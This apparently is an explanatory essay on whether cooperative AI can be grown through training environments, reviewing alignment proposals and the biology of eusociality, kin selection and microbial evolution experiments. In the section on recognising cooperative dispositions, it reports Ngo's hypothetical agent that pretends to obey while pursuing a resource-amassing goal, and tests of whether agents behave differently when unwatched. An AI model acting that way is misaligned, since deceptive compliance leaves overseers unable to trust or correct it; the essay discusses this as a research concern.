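# How fragile emergent cooperation is, and what that means for designing AI training environments

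## The proposal to grow cooperation in AI, and the ideas needed to judge it

Several AI researchers have proposed making AI systems cooperative in roughly the way nature made people cooperative. Many learning agents would share a simulated world where they do better by working together, and they would develop a habit of cooperating without anyone defining cooperation for them.

The idea comes from biology, where cooperation was long a puzzle. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, so a creature that spends effort on another's offspring should lose out. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton, in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), wrote that this had been a difficulty for evolutionary theory since Darwin. Yet cooperation evolved more than once. Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) lists genomes, cells, multicellular organisms, social insects and human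 society among the things that depend on it. The Cultural Evolution Society's teaching text *Unit 4* goes further and says that all the major transitions in the history of life involved new cooperative structures.

The idea appeals to people building AI because evolution produced cooperation without a specification. Nobody has written down what a cooperative agent should do in every situation, and the human case suggests that nobody may need to. This inference needs some care because a list of the times cooperation took hold leaves out the lineages in which it never did, and the people making the list descend from one of the successes.

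Environment design means choosing the world, tasks, payoffs and partners that agents learn with, so that a desired disposition emerges without anyone rewarding it directly. Direct training means teaching the desired behaviour through examples, written principles, human or AI feedback, or a reward for that behaviour.

### Versions of the proposal

Evan Hubinger states the proposal most plainly in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The first of the eleven is to train an agent in an environment that favours cooperation, honesty and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction from people). The basic idea is "to mimic the evolutionary forces that led to humans' general cooperativeness". Developers would then inspect the trained model with tools that reveal something of its inner workings, and start again if they found deception. Hubinger also raises the possibility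 of isolating what made people cooperative in the ancestral human environment, but doubts that anyone can easily predict which behaviour such a complex environment would ultimately favour.

Hubinger points to Richard Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* (2020) for a fuller discussion. Ngo first forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arise from agents that compete and cooperate in a rich simulated world, where each agent's progress sets new challenges for the rest. The reward might be for something as mundane as gathering virtual food, but in pursuing it the agents might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate and form coalitions. These skills, and the motives that develop with them, would come from the agents' interactions, and the choice of reward would have little influence on them.

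Ngo compares this with human history. Humans evolved general skills and drives over a very long time, and now need only a few years of learning to prepare for a modern job. If AGI follows the same pattern, a short final round of training on real work is unlikely to remove a bad motive that the long earlier phase kept reinforcing, so its motives have to be shaped during that earlier phase.

Ngo wants to instil obedience to the spirit of people's instructions, rather than kindness. Humans or human avatars would give the agents orders inside the simulated world, with a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying. Many of the orders should conflict with what the agents already want, since otherwise an agent could collect the reward while pursuing its old aims. In the discussion under the post, Ngo compares the difference in timing to starting on obedience 20% of the way through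 training instead of 99%. The introduction to the series, *Shaping safer goals*, describes its contents as "speculative brainstorming", and Ngo does not claim to be confident in any of the techniques.

*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022), better known as "LOVE in a simbox", offers a more detailed design. Cannell thinks evolution "approximately solved" the problem of aligning brains, and wants to copy the solution. On Cannell's account, a young brain first needs some general drive to learn, and empowerment, the drive to gain influence over what happens next, supplies it. (Formally, an agent maximises the mutual information between its actions and its later observations, a measure of how much one reveals about the other.) Empowerment alone would produce an agent that hoards food and power. But a child who grows up among other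 people has to predict them, and so builds an inner model of what they want. Older, inborn circuits that respond to crude cues such as facial expressions and tone of voice help the brain locate that model and connect it to the child's own motives, and this connection is empathy.

Cannell would make the connection on purpose. Developers would raise a first group of agents in a simulated world, use debugging tools to find the parts of their networks that represent other agents' interests, and build those parts into later agents to guide the wiring. Each later agent would start out selfish and end up altruistic. Switching to altruism too early would stunt the agent's learning, while switching too late would leave a powerful agent that is still selfish.

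The simulated worlds, or simboxes, serve mainly to test such designs. Agents would live in low-technology settings, with magic in place of engineering, and would not know they were in a simulation. Human judges would score the agents' altruism, but the agents would never see the scores. In the final test, an agent that had won supreme power would choose between giving up its life to revive and empower everyone else and keeping the power to everyone else's detriment.

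Both designs rely less on emergence than their evolutionary language suggests. Ngo's reward for obedience is direct training inside a simulation. Cannell's altruism comes from deliberate wiring, and Cannell expressly rejects the use of "some blind genetic evolutionary process". This affects what we can learn about each design from the biological record. Cannell argues that evolution's failures are irrelevant so long as some of its products work well enough to copy. That seems a fair reply for someone who intends to copy a mechanism. A developer who relies on the environment to produce cooperation, as in Hubinger's version, cannot use that argument and needs to know how often the environment succeeds.

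The company Softmax is now pursuing something close to Hubinger's version, which it calls "organic alignment". Softmax's *Align to flourish* takes the cells of a body as its model, since liver and muscle cells do different things but share an interest in the organism. Softmax plans for agents in simple game-like worlds to learn to align with one another in small groups. Those groups would then act as larger agents and learn to align with each other, and so on up to a scale at which they could align with people. Softmax contrasts this with steering an AI by rules, which it thinks works until the rules, or the person in charge, are wrong. *Align to flourish* sets out aims and reports no experiments, but the programme is active. Softmax's *Writing* lists an April 2026 essay on teaching AI to "supercooperate" and two more on alignment from October.

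### The prisoner's dilemma and Hamilton's rule

The prisoner's dilemma is the clearest illustration of why cooperation needs explaining. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Axelrod and Hamilton used payoffs that have since become standard. The first number in each cell goes to the player on the left, and the second goes to the partner.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
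|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does: 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. A social dilemma is any situation like this, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everybody does.

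Repeating the game can give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Suppose that after every round there is a probability w of another, and that the partner cooperates until the first defection, then always defects. A player who always cooperates has an expected total of 3/(1 − w). One who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is the better policy when w is above one half, which means the relationship is likely enough to last. Using a similar model and a computer tournament, Axelrod and Hamilton found that cooperation based on reciprocity can get started in an asocial world, do well among many other strategies, and resist invasion once established. But permanent defection is also stable, because nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who always defects.

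Kinship can produce cooperation without memory or repeated encounters. A gene that makes its carrier help others can spread if the help goes to individuals likely to carry the same gene. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads when r × b > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is relatedness, the degree to which the two share genes beyond the population average. Full siblings have an r of one half, so a gene for helping a sibling spreads only if the sibling gains more than two offspring for each one the helper gives up, and when r is zero, no gain to the recipient is large enough.

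A developer can imitate relatedness by giving each agent a share of its partner's reward. Metta AI, a simulated grid world for studying cooperation, does this with a scheme modelled on family bonds and mate selection. If an agent receives its own payoff from the table above plus a fraction s of its partner's, then against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3s and defecting is worth 5. Cooperating is therefore better only when s exceeds two thirds. Against a defector, s only has to exceed one quarter. A developer who sets s above two thirds is close to rewarding cooperation directly, which blurs the distinction between environment design and direct training.

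### How learning agents learn

The agents in most of these proposals learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into a choice of action. After the agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. A training run is the whole process of turning a network with random settings into a finished policy, often over millions of steps. The starting network and the actions the agent tries are partly random, and a number called the seed fixes all the random choices in a run. Two runs that differ only in their seeds are repeats of the same experiment.

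In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the agents all learn at the same time, so each is adapting to partners whose behaviour keeps changing. If one of two agents happens to defect early and gains from it, the other soon learns to defect in self-defence, and the first then has no reason to return to cooperating.

Training loosely resembles evolution, with reward in place of offspring. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the adjustment of a network towards its training objective as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. This pressure can act far faster than natural selection, and on far larger changes. They regard the careful design of environments as a promising way to control behaviour, because agents trained where cooperation is rewarded are more likely to become cooperative. They would also arrange the environments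 from easy to hard, because an agent has a motive to learn complex cooperation only in a situation that demands it, but will fail there without the simpler skills.

### Two distinctions

Cooperation can be unreliable in two ways that are easy to confuse. It is fragile if small changes in conditions end it. In the repeated game above, with a 60% chance of another round, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 and steady defection 6.5. If that chance falls to 40%, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, so there is no longer a reason to cooperate. Cooperation is contingent if it depends on accidents, so that it may not appear in a rerun under the same conditions. For example, two pairs of agents might learn the same repeated game with the same settings but different random seeds, and a few chance moves at the start might lead one pair to settle into cooperating and the other into defecting.

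Neither contingency nor fragility implies the other. Cooperation that arose by luck may be very hard to dislodge, and cooperation that appears in every run may vanish when the payoffs change slightly. Contingency seems the lesser problem for a developer, at least in principle, because one can train many times and keep a run that went well, though this takes more computation. Fragility is worse because the conditions in which people use an AI system will always differ from those in which it learned.

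Keeping the runs that went well requires recognising them, which is hard because an agent can cooperate in one game without having a cooperative disposition, a lasting tendency that carries over to new partners and situations. Ngo imagines an agent that learned in training to amass resources and is then given the job of running a company. It may drop the old aim, or it may work out that pretending to obey is the best way to serve that aim until it has more power. In either case, the company seems to have a good chief executive. Ngo thinks the pretence is more likely because it takes one extra inference, whereas honest service would require removing a goal that training had reinforced for a very long time.

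To address the same difficulty, Cannell wants simulated worlds without religions of divine judgement. An agent that expects a reward in the afterlife has a selfish reason to behave well, so its good conduct is weak evidence about its motives. Hammond and colleagues suggest tests in which an agent has reason to think that nobody is watching.

### What the evidence has to settle

Whether environment design can produce cooperative AI depends first on whether cooperation appears reliably, across species and across random seeds, when the conditions seem right for it. The cooperation must then persist with new partners, under different payoffs, and in worlds other than the one in which it arose. It also matters what other traits the training produces. Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that evolution gave people vengefulness, dishonesty and spite towards outsiders, and that competitive training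 could give machines the same traits. It matters, too, whom the cooperation benefits, since agents might, as Hubinger warns, be cooperative with each other and not very cooperative with people. Finally, Hubinger's standard is that a developer with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method without losing that lead, and a world rich enough to produce cooperation may take a lot of compute to simulate.

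## How often strong cooperation evolved in nature, and under what conditions

In a major evolutionary transition, formerly independent units become parts of a larger reproducing unit. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, gives three standard examples. One cell engulfed another, and the two became the eukaryotic cell, the kind that makes up animals, plants and fungi. Single cells formed many-celled bodies. Some animals, such as ants, became eusocial, living in groups where some members forgo reproduction to help others raise young.

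If transitions like these happened readily under suitable conditions, a developer who created those conditions could expect cooperation. All known eukaryotes descend from a single merger, which is some evidence against this, but multicellular life arose far more often. Eusociality is the most useful of the three to study because it arose repeatedly among insects, many of which have close relatives that still live alone.

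### Counting the origins

Only about 2% of known insect species are eusocial, though they make up most of the world's insect biomass. In *One Giant Leap*, Edward O. Wilson (2008) compared the groups in which eusociality arose with those in which it did not. Among the 50,000 to 60,000 known species of stinging wasps, bees and ants, at least seven separate lines became eusocial. None of the more than 70,000 species of parasitoid wasps and their relatives, whose females travel from victim to victim laying eggs, became eusocial, nor did any of the 5,000 species of sawflies and horntails. One of the thousands of species of bark and ambrosia beetles is eusocial, as are a handful of the roughly 4,000 aphid species and 5,000 thrips species.

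These figures don't amount to a success rate, because each species is not a separate attempt. Thousands of ant species descend from one origin, and thousands of solitary wasp species inherited their way of life from shared ancestors. Parasitoids with no nest also had little chance of founding a colony. Solitary bees are a fairer comparison, since many build nests and provision their young, yet the vast majority of bee species have stayed solitary.

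The number of origins also depends on what counts as eusocial. The most popular definition requires cooperative care of the young, a division between breeders and helpers, and overlapping generations. Kreider and Pen trace this definition to Charles Michener and Wilson in *The evolution of eusociality*. Some biologists would extend the term to any group in which reproduction is uneven, which makes eusociality a matter of degree. Others would restrict the term to species whose workers can never become breeders.

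*No Evidence That Haplodiploidy Favours the Evolution of Eusociality* (Bonifacii, Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 2026) applied three definitions of eusociality to the same 5,678 insect species and got three different counts of how often it evolved. *Life History and the Transitions to Eusociality in the Hymenoptera* (Da Silva, 2021) covered only ants, bees and stinging wasps, and its count also fell sharply under a strict definition.

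| What counts as an origin | Animals covered | Origins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared care of young, with breeders and helpers | All insects | 16 | Bonifacii and colleagues |
| The same, with each individual's role fixed before maturity | All insects | 19 | Bonifacii and colleagues |
| Queens and workers differ in body and cannot reproduce without each other | All insects | 6 | Bonifacii and colleagues |
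| Adult offspring help their mother, and few females breed | Ants, bees, stinging wasps | At least 16 | da Silva |
| Obligate eusociality, with no way back to living alone | Ants, bees, stinging wasps | 5 | da Silva |

The second definition is stricter than the first but gives more origins. After a single ancient origin of helping, fixed roles can evolve several times among the descendants. Bonifacii and colleagues also warn that fixed roles are hard to score reliably, and scoring errors can look like extra origins.

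Even after settling on a definition, biologists have to infer the history from living species, by placing them on a family tree and calculating which ancestral states would most probably have led to the present pattern. Their results can differ a great deal. For the carpenter bees and their relatives, Rehan, Leys and Schwarz (2012), in *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees with Only Two Origins*, inferred a social ancestor, at least four returns to solitary life, and only two origins of true worker castes. They concluded that the barriers to eusociality were extremely high. Da Silva, using newer data, inferred a solitary ancestor and three separate origins of eusociality in the same bees. Counts based on broad definitions are therefore uncertain. Strict counts, which include only the times that insects committed irreversibly to colonial life, agree better, at around half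 a dozen.

### Nests, food and the length of the season

Wilson found that every species at the earliest stages of eusociality protects a lasting, defensible nest with dependable food in reach. Nearly all bark and ambrosia beetles live in dead wood, which soon rots, but the one eusocial species bores into living eucalyptus, where its tunnels can last up to 37 years. The eusocial aphids and thrips live in galls, which are swellings of plant tissue that supply food and shelter. The eusocial shrimps nest in sponges.

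Wilson thinks a species that has such a nest needs little further change to become eusocial. When experimenters force solitary bees of certain species to share a nest, the bees divide up the foraging, tunnelling and guarding, apparently because each bee moves on from a job that another is already doing. A single gene variant that kept daughters at home might then be enough to start a colony. On this account, eusociality is rare because it requires several preconditions at once, and because selection on individuals keeps favouring those that leave and breed.

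Wilson also thought that feeding larvae as they grow, instead of sealing each one up with all the food it will need, was a key preparation for eusociality in bees and wasps. Da Silva's data only partly support this. In the family that includes honeybees and carpenter bees, eusociality evolved at a higher rate in lineages that feed their larvae gradually. But all the sweat bees in the data seal their larvae up, and eusociality evolved among them at least six times.

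Dormancy shows a more regular pattern. In 14 of the 15 origins of eusociality outside the ants, larvae stopped lying dormant through the bad season either before eusociality arose or at the same point on the evolutionary tree. The change may go with a breeding season long enough for two broods, so that daughters from the first can help with the second. Da Silva cautions that the pattern may simply reflect that mothers must still be alive when their daughters are adults before any daughter can help.

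### The monogamy hypothesis

A good nest makes help worthwhile, but a daughter who stays to help gives up having young of her own. Jacobus Boomsma, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, has proposed that she can still pass on as many of her genes if her parents mate only with each other for life. *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* (Boomsma, 2009) argues that permanently sterile castes arose only in such families.

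The argument is easiest to follow for ordinary diploid inheritance, in which every animal gets half its genes from each parent. A daughter can leave and raise her own young, to whom she is related by 0.5, or stay and help her mother produce more siblings. By Hamilton's rule, staying pays when

b × (relatedness to siblings) > c × (relatedness to own young),

where b is the number of extra siblings that her help produces and c is the number of young she gives up. If her mother has only ever had one mate, her siblings are related to her by 0.5 as well. The two values cancel, and staying pays whenever b is greater than c. A daughter who could have raised three young alone has to add more than three siblings. (The twofold gain needed in the earlier example of helping a sibling arose because the help there produced nephews and nieces, who are less closely related to the helper.)

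If the mother has mated with two males who father equal shares of her young, half of a daughter's siblings are full siblings, with a relatedness of 0.5, and the rest are half-siblings, with a relatedness of 0.25. Her average relatedness to them is 0.375, so selection favors staying to help only if b/c exceeds 0.5/0.375, or 4/3. A daughter who could raise three offspring alone would have to add more than four siblings by helping. With n equal fathers, the threshold is 2n/(n + 1), which is 1.6 for four fathers and approaches 2 as the number of fathers grows.

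Under lifelong monogamy, even a tiny advantage to helping is enough for selection to favour it, provided the advantage persists. Every daughter in every brood is in the same position, so selection can favour workers that help unconditionally for their whole lives. If the mother took a new mate halfway through her life, her later young would be only half-siblings of her earlier daughters, who would then be less related to them than to their own offspring.

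Mating records support the hypothesis. *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera* (Boomsma, 2025) cites evidence that the ancestors of the social bees, wasps and ants founded colonies through a single female that had mated once. The evidence comes from a comparison of 267 eusocial species, in which single mating was the ancestral state in all eight eusocial lines with data, out of nine then recognised. Queens with many mates, such as honeybee queens, evolved later. Queens with more than two effective mates are found only in species whose workers can no longer mate and found their own colonies, so the workers could not return to breeding alone when relatedness fell.

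Aphids also fit this pattern, because their eusocial colonies are the offspring of one female reproducing without a mate, so the members are clones with a relatedness of 1. According to a count published with the same comparison, eusociality arose about 17 times in aphids, more often than in any other group. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, a review and model of worker sterility, also points to a strong association between monogamy and helping siblings in birds and mammals.

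We can't tell from the mating records whether single mating came before eusociality or evolved along with it. Monogamy alone is also not enough to produce permanent castes. According to Boomsma, sweat bees seldom mate more than once, but they never evolved such castes.

Researchers disagree about whether eusociality requires monogamy. In a simulation published by Rees-Baylis, Pen and Kreider in 2024, mothers could underfeed their offspring, and small offspring did better by staying as workers. Eusociality evolved without strict monogamy. Da Silva (2024), in *Eusocial workers must evolve before maternal control*, objects that a mother gains nothing from undersized daughters unless they already tend to stay and help, so helping has to evolve first. Boomsma replies that the monogamy hypothesis has always been about permanent castes only, whereas the simulation modeled the flexible helping seen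 in sweat bees.

Field measurements narrow the disagreement. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* combines a model with data on the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*. In the model, eusociality can evolve even when females mate with two or three males, if colonies are productive enough. At the productivity measured in real wasps, it can begin to spread only if females mate with one male. Monogamy therefore seems to have helped by lowering the required benefit to a level colonies could reach, rather than being strictly necessary.

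### Haplodiploidy, and the limits of comparing species

An older and more famous explanation is haplodiploidy, the genetic system of ants, bees and wasps, in which females develop from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones. Because a father has only one set of genes, full sisters are more closely related to each other (0.75) than to their own daughters (0.5). Hamilton suggested that this made sisters unusually willing to help each other. It would explain why eusociality seems to have evolved more times in the Hymenoptera (ants, bees, wasps and sawflies) than in all other insects combined, even though the order makes up only 6 to 8% of insect diversity.

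The argument from haplodiploidy is incomplete, as Kreider and Pen explain, because a female is related to her brothers by only 0.25. If her mother produces equal numbers of sons and daughters, her average relatedness to siblings is 0.5, the same as to her own offspring. Haplodiploidy can still favour helping under some patterns of sex ratio, but nobody knows whether those patterns existed when eusociality began.

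Statistical tests nevertheless seemed to support Hamilton. *Does haplodiploidy help drive the evolution of insect eusociality?* (Joshi and Wiens, 2023) compared 874 families of insects and their close relatives, and found a link with two of its three methods. Bonifacii and colleagues think such findings are probably an artefact. The Hymenoptera became haplodiploid once, at the base of the group, so their many origins of eusociality count as only one test of the hypothesis. Anything else the group shares, such as parental care, monogamy or a powerful sting, would explain the pattern equally well.

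To avoid this mistake, Bonifacii and colleagues counted changes in haplodiploidy itself. They found ten across all insects and compared each haplodiploid group with a close diploid relative. Eusociality was more common on the haplodiploid side in three pairs and on the diploid side in one, and the other six showed no difference. They also found no effect using three kinds of regression. They could have missed a weak effect, since they estimated that they would need about 30 such changes for an 80% chance of confirming a three-to-one ratio. Still, the evidence that had seemed to support a link between haplodiploidy and eusociality for half a century came largely from one order of insects.

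The evidence that monogamy, secure nests and long seasons favor eusociality has a similar weakness, because these conditions tend to occur together in the same lineages. Researchers can't isolate one by changing only the mating system of a solitary wasp population and observing the result over a million years. Comparing species can show which conditions usually accompanied eusociality, but not how often those conditions would produce it if they recurred.

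The count of eusocial lines also leaves open how much their evolution depended on chance. A bee species with one mate per female, a good nest and a long season may have stayed solitary because it lacked some condition that no one has noticed, or because the right mutation never arose. The count also mostly misses eusocial lines that died out early. A developer would want to know how often cooperation evolves under fixed conditions, which requires repeatable experiments.

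### The dispute over kin selection

Wilson knew the same insects but came to doubt that relatedness mattered much. Genetic diversity lowers relatedness within a colony, yet some harvester ant colonies with more of it grow and reproduce much faster, and in one leaf-cutter ant species it seems to improve resistance to a soil fungus. In his view, the advantage of the group drives the evolution of eusociality, and close kinship is mostly a by-product of offspring staying in the nest.

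In 2010 Wilson, Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita went further and criticized inclusive fitness, the standard method of adding up an animal's effects on its relatives and weighting each by relatedness. They argued that the method was inaccurate and unnecessary, and proposed instead a mathematical model of a queen whose offspring either leave to breed or stay to help. They concluded from the model that relatedness does not drive the evolution of eusociality, that workers are in effect robots built by the queen, and that eusociality is very hard to evolve.

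Many biologists objected. Boomsma and colleagues summed up their case in the title of a short reply, *Only full-sibling families evolved eusociality* (2011). Liao, Rong and Queller did the most to settle the matter in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (2015), because they accepted the disputed method and used it to test the 2010 conclusions. In the simpler version of the 2010 model, all offspring were genetically identical to their mother. This fixed relatedness at 1, so the model couldn't show what happens when relatedness falls.

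Liao and colleagues modeled offspring that mixed between nests before deciding whether to help. Each stayed with her own mother with probability r and otherwise joined a random one. As r fell, helpers had to raise the queen's birth rate by more before eusociality could evolve. When r was zero, even a thousandfold increase was not enough.

The result reversed when the queen's genes controlled whether daughters became workers. Eusociality then evolved more easily, and lower relatedness helped, because a queen loses little by turning another female's daughters into workers. So workers and queens can have conflicting interests, which the view of workers as robots leaves out.

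The claim that eusociality is very hard to evolve came largely from assuming that the first worker contributes nothing until a second joins. Under that assumption, in the example that Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson explored most, eusociality needed an eightfold rise in the queen's birth rate. When Liao and colleagues let the first worker provide half the benefit of two, a threefold rise was enough.

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson later wrote that they did not consider relatedness unimportant, though at least one of them continued to argue that it only speeds up the spread of genes for helping. The critics have a much stronger case on that point, because both the extended model and the mating records support them. Wilson's ecological conditions still matter if the critics are right, since Hamilton's rule also requires a large enough benefit, which a defensible nest helps to provide.

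### Losses, and lineages that never went back

Sweat bees (family Halictidae) have lost eusociality many times. Danforth (2002) estimated three origins and up to twelve losses, while Jones, Rubin and Dudchenko (2021) give two origins and a dozen losses. Da Silva counts at least six origins, based on newer observations of one tribe in which eusociality seems to appear and disappear quickly. The evolutionary tree for that tribe is too unresolved to count the losses.

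Some of these losses coincided with ordinary changes. Wilson describes two species of sweat bee that switched from collecting the pollen of many plants to that of only a few, and also went back from simple eusocial life to solitary life. Relying on fewer plants shortens the harvesting season, so mothers no longer overlap with grown daughters who could help them. In the hover wasps, da Silva found a return to simpler family life in a lineage that had moved from a seasonless climate to a seasonal one. This sort of cooperation is fragile because it depends on a long season.

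According to *Phylogeny and evolution of eusocial insects*, a comparison of ants and bees, eusociality evolved once in ants and has never been lost, while its origins in sweat bees date back only 20 to 25 million years. Chenoweth, Tierney and colleagues (2007), in *Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions*, add termites, honeybees, stingless bees and the social wasps to the lineages that never lost it. All these lineages are at least 65 million years old.

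The usual explanation is that a lineage passes a point of no return once its workers have bodies that cannot mate or found a nest, because it then has no solitary way of life to resume. Chenoweth and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the pattern, because they also found no losses of social life in the allodapine bees, whose societies are simple and more than 40 million years old. In da Silva's later reconstruction, however, eusociality does disappear in parts of that group, which weakens the example. Kreider and Pen make the more basic objection that nobody has explained why a role that is irreversible for an individual should also be irreversible for its descendants.

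If the usual explanation is even roughly right, ant workers remain cooperative partly because they have lost the means to do anything else. A capable AI agent would still be able to defect. Ants are therefore good evidence that cooperation can last for a very long time, but weaker evidence that it would last among agents that could still profit by defecting.

### Commoner forms of cooperation

Cooperation looks much less rare outside eusocial colonies. Biologists commonly estimate that single cells evolved into simple many-celled forms at least 25 times, although large bodies with many kinds of tissue arose in only about half a dozen groups.

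Bourke explains that the first step may have been easy because lasting multicellularity began when the daughters of one cell stayed attached to it. The cells were clones with a relatedness of 1, so a cell that gave up reproducing lost nothing if its neighbours reproduced instead, and the cells had no conflict to resolve at first. Softmax uses the cells of a body as its model for aligning AI agents, but agents with separate rewards don't start with the shared interests those cells had.

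Milder cooperation is even more common, and much of it doesn't require such close kinship. Turner's *The Evolution of Cooperation and Division of Labour in Insects* gives several examples. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for roost-mates that failed to feed, favouring those that have helped them before. Some meerkats stand guard while others forage. Florida scrub jays help to rear their younger siblings, and some male side-blotched lizards use markings to recognise potential partners, with whom they defend territory. Groups of unrelated animals occur regularly among vertebrates that breed cooperatively but are rare among bees, wasps and ants, according to *Nest founding by mixed kin groups in communally nesting orchid bees*.

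These animals keep their own chance to reproduce, and many of them help only when it is likely to be worthwhile. Most developers want an AI agent to behave more like these animals than like a sterile worker, so the rarity of eusociality probably makes their task look harder than it is. A species can also have the ability to cooperate but rarely use it. Wilson reports that in the Japanese bee *Ceratina flavipes*, two females share a nest in only slightly more than one case in a thousand. When they do, one lays the eggs and guards the entrance while the other forages.

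## Evolution experiments with microbes, robots and self-copying programs

Microbes reproduce so fast that biologists can start many populations from the same ancestor, keep them under the same conditions, and count how many become cooperative. These experiments also resemble designing training environments for AI.

### Yeast that formed clusters

Baker's yeast normally lives as single cells. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) grew ten populations of it in shaken tubes. Once a day they let each tube stand for 45 minutes, then moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh food. After a week they replaced the standing period with a brief spin in a centrifuge. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so they were more likely to be transferred. After 60 transfers, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. The clusters were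 34% fitter than single cells under this selection, but seemed to be about 10% less fit without it.

*Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces the yeast's clusters to the loss of a single gene, which leaves daughter cells attached after dividing, as in the first many-celled bodies. A new cluster breaks off at one cell and consists almost entirely of that cell's descendants, so freeloading mutants soon end up in clusters of their own kind. The yeast needed no further adaptation to keep freeloaders out of cooperative clusters.

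The result also holds for the dairy yeast *Kluyveromyces lactis*, a distant relative of baker's yeast. In *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, all ten populations contained clusters within about 70 generations, although free-riding single cells persisted. The timing varies more than the outcome. *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity* compared the two species and found clusters in all six populations of dairy yeast by day 7, but none in baker's yeast until day 19. Later changes were also repeatable. In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) followed ten populations of snowflake yeast through 1,000 daily rounds, or nearly 5,000 generations. Yeast with a doubled genome arose within the first 50 days and persisted in all ten populations.

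However, selection by settling favors size itself, and *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that settling is not meant to recreate any particular natural environment. It is therefore closer to direct training than to environment design. A living predator is a more natural pressure, but it was less reliable in one experiment. When biologists exposed the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* to a filter-feeding predator, two of five populations evolved multicellular forms in about 750 generations.

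### Bacterial mats and the cheats that sink them

The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* readily evolves a simple kind of cooperation in unshaken broth. Some mutants overproduce a glue that holds daughter cells together, and the cells form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making glue takes resources, so cells that stop making it but stay in the mat, which biologists call cheats, do better than their neighbours. The cheats multiply until the mat falls apart. A three-day-old mat in which about a quarter of the cells were cheats collapsed under 79 milligrams of glass beads, while a mat of cooperators alone held 432 milligrams.

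In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) tried using the cheats as seeds for new mats. Each mat had to stay intact for six days and produce some cheats in that time. The cheats then had three days to produce new glue-makers, one of which founded the next mat. The team ran 120 separate lines this way, and all were extinct by the sixth round.

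They then added competition between lines. They divided 120 mats into 15 populations of eight, and whenever a line failed, a randomly chosen surviving line from the same population replaced it. After ten rounds, all 15 populations still had viable lines because selection among groups had prevented total extinction. The evolved lines left more offspring mats than their ancestors did, even though each mat contained fewer cells.

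Survival was repeatable, but the lines did not all adapt in the same way. In the fittest line, a mutation created a genetic switch that flipped cells quickly between the two forms. This switch arose only once, and only because earlier mutations had closed off other routes.

### What happens when strangers share a body

When food runs out, thousands of social amoebae (*Dictyostelium discoideum*) gather into one body, and about a fifth of them die to form a stalk that lifts the rest up as spores. Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann and David Queller tested what happens when the amoebae rarely share a body with close relatives. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) describes their experiment, which started 24 lines from one clone and ran them for 31 rounds. In each round, the team thoroughly mixed a million spores, then let them grow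 and gather again.

After about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines had evolved to cheat their ancestor by putting more than their share of cells into spores. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form a stalk and spores on their own, and in the worst line the figure was 69%.

Mutation alone did not cause this. The researchers also kept 90 lines in which a single randomly picked amoeba founded each new colony, so mutations built up with little selection. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, none of these lines lost the ability to form fruiting bodies (the stalk with its spores). The team calculated from this that a colony descended from one cell could go through at least 100 generations of division before cheats became a problem.

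When Walker and colleagues sequenced the 24 mixed lines, they found 15 different mutations in the same gene, so the breakdown of cooperation was also fairly repeatable. In another experiment, where the amoebae never reached the multicellular stage, mutants that could not form fruiting bodies barely increased, which suggests that their advantage in the mixed lines came from cheating.

The experiment with the 90 lines was an indirect comparison, since it measured mutation and not selection among relatives. In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) made a direct comparison using two variants of the mould *Neurospora crassa*, one able to fuse with other individuals and one not. Cooperation stayed high in the lines that could not fuse but fell in every line that could, and spore yield in those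 lines dropped on average to about a third.

Some differences between mixed and unmixed groups have nothing to do with cheating. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) combined eight wild strains of *Dictyostelium* and kept twelve populations at high relatedness and twelve at low relatedness. One strain won in all twelve high-relatedness populations, while three strains shared the lead in all twelve low-relatedness populations. Cheating did not explain this very repeatable difference.

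The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* also builds fruiting bodies when it starves. Biologists grew some lines for 1,000 generations in conditions where cooperation was useless. Several lost the ability to build fruiting bodies properly and cheated when mixed with their ancestor. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* notes that such cheats have repeatedly spread in the laboratory, sometimes leading to population crashes and even extinction.

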